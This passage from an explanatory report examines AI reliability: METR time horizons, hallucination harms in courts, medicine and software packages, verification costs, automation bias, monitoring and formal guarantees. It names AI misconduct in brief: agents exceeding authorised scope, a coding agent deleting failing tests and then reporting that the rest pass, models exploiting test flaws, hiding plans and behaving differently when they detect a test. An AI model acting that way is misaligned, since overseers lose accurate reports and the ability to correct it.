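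The data are also sparse. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could change the result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that giving all models the same slope predicts held-out results better than fitting a separate slope to each. With a common slope, every model has the same ratio between its two horizons. This suggests some of Opus 4.5's unusual ratio is noise.

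Mixing easy and hard tasks can also produce a low ratio. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the rest. Its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is 40 minutes. With a single constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 58 minutes. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer only because the long tasks the agent still solves are mostly easy ones.

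*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this. If METR's curve puts the 80% horizon at no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could have come from tasks whose failure rates are constant within each task but differ between tasks. Opus 4.5 easily meets this condition. Its 80% horizon of 27 minutes is therefore inconsistent with a single half-life for all tasks, but each task could still have its own half-life.

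### Running the same task again

An average success rate of 50% can describe two very different agents.

| | Solves half the tasks every time | Solves every task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds in all of eight runs | 50% | 0.4% |
| Succeeds at least once in eight runs | 50% | 99.6% |

Retrying is enough for the agent on the right if there is a way to recognise a correct result. Retrying doesn't help the agent on the left, but its users can learn which tasks to give it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), researchers at Princeton therefore also measure how consistent outcomes are, instead of relying on average success alone. Measuring consistency takes some care, and they had to correct the calculation in an earlier version after readers found a mistake.

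Real agents fall somewhere between the two. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Even a vote that always picked a correct answer when there was one couldn't raise its success rate on those tasks much above two-thirds. Across METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent (Nguyen and Fithian, cited in Zhao). Models therefore repeat many of their errors from one run to the next on real software tasks, and voting fails when errors are shared.

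Repeated runs can also test whether the failure rate falls during a task. If each task has its own constant rate, a model is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long. If the rate falls during a task, succeeding twice is less likely than succeeding once at the longer task, because the model has to get through the riskier early part again.

Zhao found no model for which this was clearly so. For five leading models on the original suite, succeeding twice was clearly easier, which suggests that the failure rate rises, either from the start or after staying level for a while. In a separate analysis that Zhao cites, requiring four successes in a row shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4, whereas a constant failure rate would shorten it by a factor of 4.

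However, Zhao's test relies on several assumptions that METR's data can't verify, including that difficulty varies in the same way among short and long tasks. The result also disappeared on the newer suite when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. A rising rate could mean that mistakes build up, or merely that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations.

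### The trend and its limits

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled about every seven months, and that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. By May 2026, METR's best 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, for Claude Mythos Preview. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, but METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test suite had too few tasks that long. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 5 to 66 hours.

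Equal steps on METR's chart don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. An increase in task length from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

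Models did much worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Nobody has measured the length of task that agents can complete 99% of the time. METR says this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. The estimate drops to 10 minutes if task length is treated as a difficulty rating, and to 50 seconds with Hamilton's falling failure rate.

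Figures from real work are lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks is growing far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

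OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of the longer tasks, more than the 21% (46% squared) that a constant failure rate would predict. Differences between kinds of task probably account for much of the gap, since the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the software that runs OpenAI's models.

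## What persistence or success would mean for use and risk

The harm from a language model's errors depends on how hard they are to check as well as how common they are. An agent that completes a third of its tasks is useful to an engineer who can tell which ones it completed, but it can do damage when the user can't tell or doesn't check. More reliable models would make fewer errors and would also change how much effort checking takes.

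### Harms so far

The best-documented cases of hallucination come from courts, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the citations in a brief. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions in which a party relied on AI-invented content, usually fake citations. The list held 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*). By October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a software vendor.

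More lawyers use language models, more judges look for invented cases, and the public sends Charlotin many of his examples, so a nineteenfold rise in his list in under 17 months doesn't show that models got worse. Charlotin counts only court decisions, so the list leaves out every fake citation that nobody noticed. It also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many accurate briefs lawyers have written with AI.

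Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark lawsuit in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he filed more false ones after the court warned him. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

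A Louisiana lawyer made a similar mistake, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). His clerk found invented quotations in a draft, so he asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the original ruling, and fined him $1,000. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal.

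Courts have generally left lawyers free to use AI and held them responsible for the result. One US state has changed its rules to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The output of specialised tools still needs checking, since a 2025 article the library cites found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools with retrieval.

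Invented software packages create a security risk because programmers install packages by name from public registries. If models keep recommending a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and upload malicious code. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of code. About 5% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with about 22% for open models. When the researchers repeated some of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came up every time, so an attacker could predict them. Newer models probably invent fewer names than these older ones, but an attacker could still exploit a single name that recurs.

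The evidence from medicine is thinner. An audit of AI note-taking tools intended for doctors in Ontario found that some gave incorrect, incomplete or invented information, according to a May 2026 CBC report relayed in home.social's *#aihallucinations*. The faults appeared during procurement, so they don't show that any patient was harmed. In a 2024 study of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts. laoujin (2026), in *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people*, calls medical errors of this kind hard to audit. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that one company's tool for doctors erased the recording after transcribing it, so nobody could check the transcript against it.

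The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. These counts cover all kinds of AI and harm, including deliberate misuse, so they are weak evidence about hallucination in particular.

### When checking costs more than writing

Suppose a lawyer who costs $200 an hour needs 15 hours to research and write a brief with 60 citations, for a total of $3,000. A model writes the brief in minutes for almost nothing, but the lawyer needs ten minutes per citation to check that the case exists and supports the argument. Checking all 60 costs $2,000, and each false citation takes another hour to replace.

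The table shows the expected cost of each approach, assuming that when an unchecked brief contains a false citation, the court notices half the time and the lawyer then loses $40,000, roughly the award in the New York case.

| Share of citations that are false | Written by hand | Written by AI and checked | Written by AI, not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,000 | $3,200 | $20,000 |
| 1% | $3,000 | $2,120 | $9,100 |
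| 0.1% | $3,000 | $2,012 | $1,200 |

If 10% of the model's citations are false, using it saves nothing. At 1%, it saves almost a third of the cost, provided that the lawyer checks the citations. At 0.1%, a lawyer who considers only his own costs will stop checking. The threshold is about 0.18%, a rate at which roughly one brief in ten contains a false citation.

That calculation leaves out what other people lose. The client in New York lost the case by default. According to The Straits Times, Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that invented citations waste the time and money of the court and the other side. If the full harm is five times the lawyer's own loss, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls to about 0.03%. Between 0.03% and 0.18%, the lawyer is better off skipping a check that everyone else would want. Larger penalties would narrow that gap.

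### Unreliability as a brake

Costs like these slow the adoption of AI, and some researchers think this also limits the risk of catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out the reasoning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*:

1. AI does good or harm mainly when people and organisations use it, so the speed of adoption matters more than the speed of research.
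2. Adoption is slow where errors are costly. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as reoffending, and found that most still rely on statistical methods that are decades old.
3. A system has to perform reliably in minor roles before anyone trusts it with major ones.
4. A system that misreads instructions in a dangerous way will fail in the minor roles. A robot that steals paperclips because its owner told it to fetch some "as quickly as possible" will soon be back at the factory.

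They expect market forces to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. They therefore regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its developers' or users' intentions, as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Their analysis leaves out military AI, and they acknowledge that a very large company could do enormous damage before its carelessness put it out of business.

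One of their own examples shows that the filter can let unreliable tools through. A tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a maker of hospital software, looked accurate in the company's tests, and hospitals were using it before it came out that it missed two-thirds of cases there. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

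The AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption, even if hospitals are cautious. It cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. xAI took Grok down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The group also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

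These figures show that people use unreliable systems, not that they hand over control to them. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still decides on the treatment. But doctors often use chatbots this way without asking the hospital, so no committee tests the chatbot in that role, and the third step of the argument fails.

Unreliability probably slows adoption least inside the AI companies. The AI Futures Project expects them to be among the most important adopters, because they are lightly regulated and very good at using their own models. Capable agents acted outside their authorised scope several times in 2026, in some cases while their developers were still testing them and before customers could reject them.

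### Harmful acts that only have to work once

In their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They consider schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies badly defended.

Attackers can also make do with less reliable systems, because they may need only one success in many attempts. Suppose a business needs an agent to handle 100 payments without a mistake. If the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance that it gets all 100 right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time would be worthless to the business, but a criminal who used it for 100 attempts would have a 99.4% chance of at least one success, since the chance that all of them fail is also 0.95¹⁰⁰.

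Attackers can make up for a model's unreliability by trying repeatedly if failed attempts use few resources, are independent of one another and are unlikely to alert the victim. Phishing emails come close to meeting these conditions. Making a biological weapon doesn't, because each failed attempt uses up materials and time, and the attacker may not be able to tell which step went wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan add that biological attacks depend on equipment and practical skill that a model can't supply. Unreliability is therefore a much better safeguard against biological attacks than against fraud.

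Unreliability only partly limits the use of AI in cyberattacks. On evidence up to late 2025, AI couldn't reliably carry out attacks from start to finish without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. But an attacker who can step in when the agent gets stuck doesn't need that level of reliability.

### Checking when errors are rare

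If models become reliable, people will check them less. The lawyer in the cost example stops checking because it is no longer worth the effort. People are also bad at spotting rare problems, even when they try.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people miss more of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, much as airport screeners look for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

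Suppose people who check AI answers miss 16% of errors when 10% of answers are wrong, and 30% of errors when 1% are wrong. In 10,000 answers, they would miss 160 of 1,000 errors in the first case and 30 of 100 in the second. A tenfold drop in the model's error rate would therefore reduce undetected errors only about fivefold. If the improved accuracy led people to ask the model ten times as many questions, 300 errors would go undetected, nearly twice as many as before.

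People also defer to automated advice, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some students had an automated aid that was set up to miss certain events. They caught 59% of those events, while students without the aid caught 97%.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

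Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* mentions a study in which clinicians became worse at finding tumours during colonoscopies after several months of working with AI. In the original Polish study, the share of colonoscopies done without AI that found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between patients could explain some of the drop.

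Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, continuous monitoring and automatic cut-offs to having a person approve every action. They expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose out to a competitor with fewer checks. Airports guard against careless screening by inserting images of fictitious weapons among those of real bags. A company could likewise plant known errors among a model's answers, which would keep its reviewers alert and show how many errors they catch.

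### Wider delegation

More reliable systems would get more important work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the danger from a system outside human control depends on the importance of what it is connected to, the outside resources it can access and the actions it is allowed to take. It warns that competition may push companies to relax expensive limits on permissions and access. It also predicts more disruption to jobs if agents can reliably manage long sequences of tasks.

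More reliable models would also help malicious users. A false step in instructions can ruin a criminal's project, just as it can ruin a chemist's. A model that flagged its uncertain answers would show the criminal which steps to confirm elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a model that follows rules reliably would also refuse harmful requests reliably, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or phishing. They would put most of the defences outside the model, such as in email filters and browsers. Their argument seems right for phishing, but it is less convincing for requests that are dangerous in almost any context.

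### Oversight that becomes possible

People can't read everything that thousands of agents do, so developers use other models to monitor them. Suppose the agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, too many for a small team to investigate. One that wrongly flags 0.01% raises about 100, which the team could manage. The second monitor would be far more useful even if it caught no more of the harmful actions, but it would still be a poor safeguard if it missed the same problems the agents miss.

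A more ambitious idea is to prove in advance that a system will stay within set limits. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their scheme has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

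Suppose an AI controls the gates of the Corrie Dam. The specification is that the water must never rise above 40 metres. According to the world model, the reservoir covers one square kilometre, rivers bring in at most 200 cubic metres of water a second, and the open gates release 250. The gates take ten minutes to open, and a fixed rule opens them whenever the water reaches 39 metres, whatever the AI recommends.

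In those ten minutes, at most 120,000 cubic metres flow in, which raises the water by 12 centimetres. After that, more water flows out than in. The level therefore never exceeds 39.12 metres, even if the AI is badly mistaken or is trying to flood the valley.

But if a storm brings 300 cubic metres a second, the water passes 40 metres in under five hours. The proof is still correct, because it covers only inflows of up to 200. Someone still has to check that the world model fits the real river, just as they would check that a formal rule means what its author intended. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 critique that nobody can model the physical world well enough to prove much about it. This objection is serious for guarantees about whole societies or human bodies, but weaker for dams, where engineers already work with worst-case floods.

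Formal limits are easier to set when they concern only software, because a rule that an agent can't delete backups doesn't require a model of the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of much research on catastrophic risk, also recommend formal verification, minimal permissions and reversible actions. Better symbolic reasoning would make such safeguards easier to build, because models could write much of the code and many of the proofs, and a small program could check them.

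### A standard for false statements

*Truthful AI* (Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Applying this standard doesn't require establishing what the system intended.

A model might give the wrong birthday for Walter Pell, the retired land surveyor. If it has an internal signal that it lacks the answer, guessing is negligent. The error may be excusable if the model learned a misprinted date from a newspaper and has no indication that the date is wrong. Fewer errors would be excusable as models got better at detecting when they lack an answer.

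A Canadian tribunal applied a similar idea to a company in 2024, when it found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay damages to a bereaved customer. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a discount after his flight. laoujin uses the case to show that a company can't escape liability by blaming its chatbot. According to Stanford HAI, it is unresolved who should pay when one company builds the model and another uses it.

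Evans and colleagues suggest that institutions evaluate systems before release and judge complaints afterwards. They worry that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship. This danger is smaller for facts anyone can look up, such as birthdays and court citations, than for disputed questions in history or economics.

### Error and deception

An accurate model can still deceive people by leading them to a false belief despite having the right information. A test of factual accuracy can't distinguish this from an error caused by wrong information.

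The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, separates accuracy from honesty. The researchers ask a model a question in a neutral setting to find out what it treats as true. They then put it under pressure to say something else, for instance by having it speak for a company that would benefit from a false claim. Suppose Pell's real birthday is 4 March:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate under pressure? | Honest? |
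|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 4 March | Yes | Yes |
| 4 March | 9 March | No | No |
| 9 March | 9 March | No | Yes |
| 9 March | 4 March | Yes | No |

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The models they tested are now old, but the distinction between accuracy and honesty applies to any model. A developer could eliminate every error in the third row and leave the second row unchanged.

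A model can also mislead without stating anything false. For example, a coding agent might delete three failing tests and then accurately report that all remaining tests pass. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" can also say it when it does know the answer. Training that rewards abstention makes this concealment harder to notice, because the same words may reflect real ignorance.

Training can produce misleading behaviour without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human judges that it was right, without making it right more often. The report also finds growing evidence that models can exploit flaws in tests and learn to hide their plans to do so. Its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), notes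 that hallucinations have become less common, while some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently.

This last ability threatens the argument that unreliability acts as a brake. A system that behaves well in minor roles because it is being observed would pass every stage and be given important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can catch it by examining a system's internals and using other AI systems. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near human ability, but expects them to fail against systems far more capable than their overseers. It compares relying on them in that case to using ordinary computer security against a national intelligence service. The two sides disagree mostly about how capable AI will become, and measuring hallucination can't settle that disagreement.

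### Reliable only where answers can be checked

AI may also become dependable in mathematics and programming, where software can check the results, but remain erratic in work that calls for judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's jobs to shift towards specifying tasks and supervising AI, and the work left to people in this case would fit that description well. A benefits office could use a solver for the arithmetic while officials decide what counts as hardship.

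The danger is that people would trust the system equally in both kinds of work. Someone who has seen a model produce a hundred correct proofs may believe its legal advice too. Training could make this worse. Where software can't check an answer, developers often have to reward what people approve of, which can make answers more convincing but no more accurate, as in the experiment with human judges.

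Attackers would benefit because they can check much of their work. An attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, so an agent can keep trying and learn from the result. Defenders have no single test that shows a computer is secure, but they can run the same attacks on their own systems first. Kapoor and Narayanan note that earlier tools for finding vulnerabilities became mainstays of defence for this reason. Finding vulnerabilities first helps a large technology company more than a rural hospital with nobody to install the fixes.

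Oversight of AI also depends on judgment, and METR's staff did not find the evaluations that models designed useful. If models remain much better at programming than at this kind of judgment, AI will speed up building new systems more than deciding how to test them.
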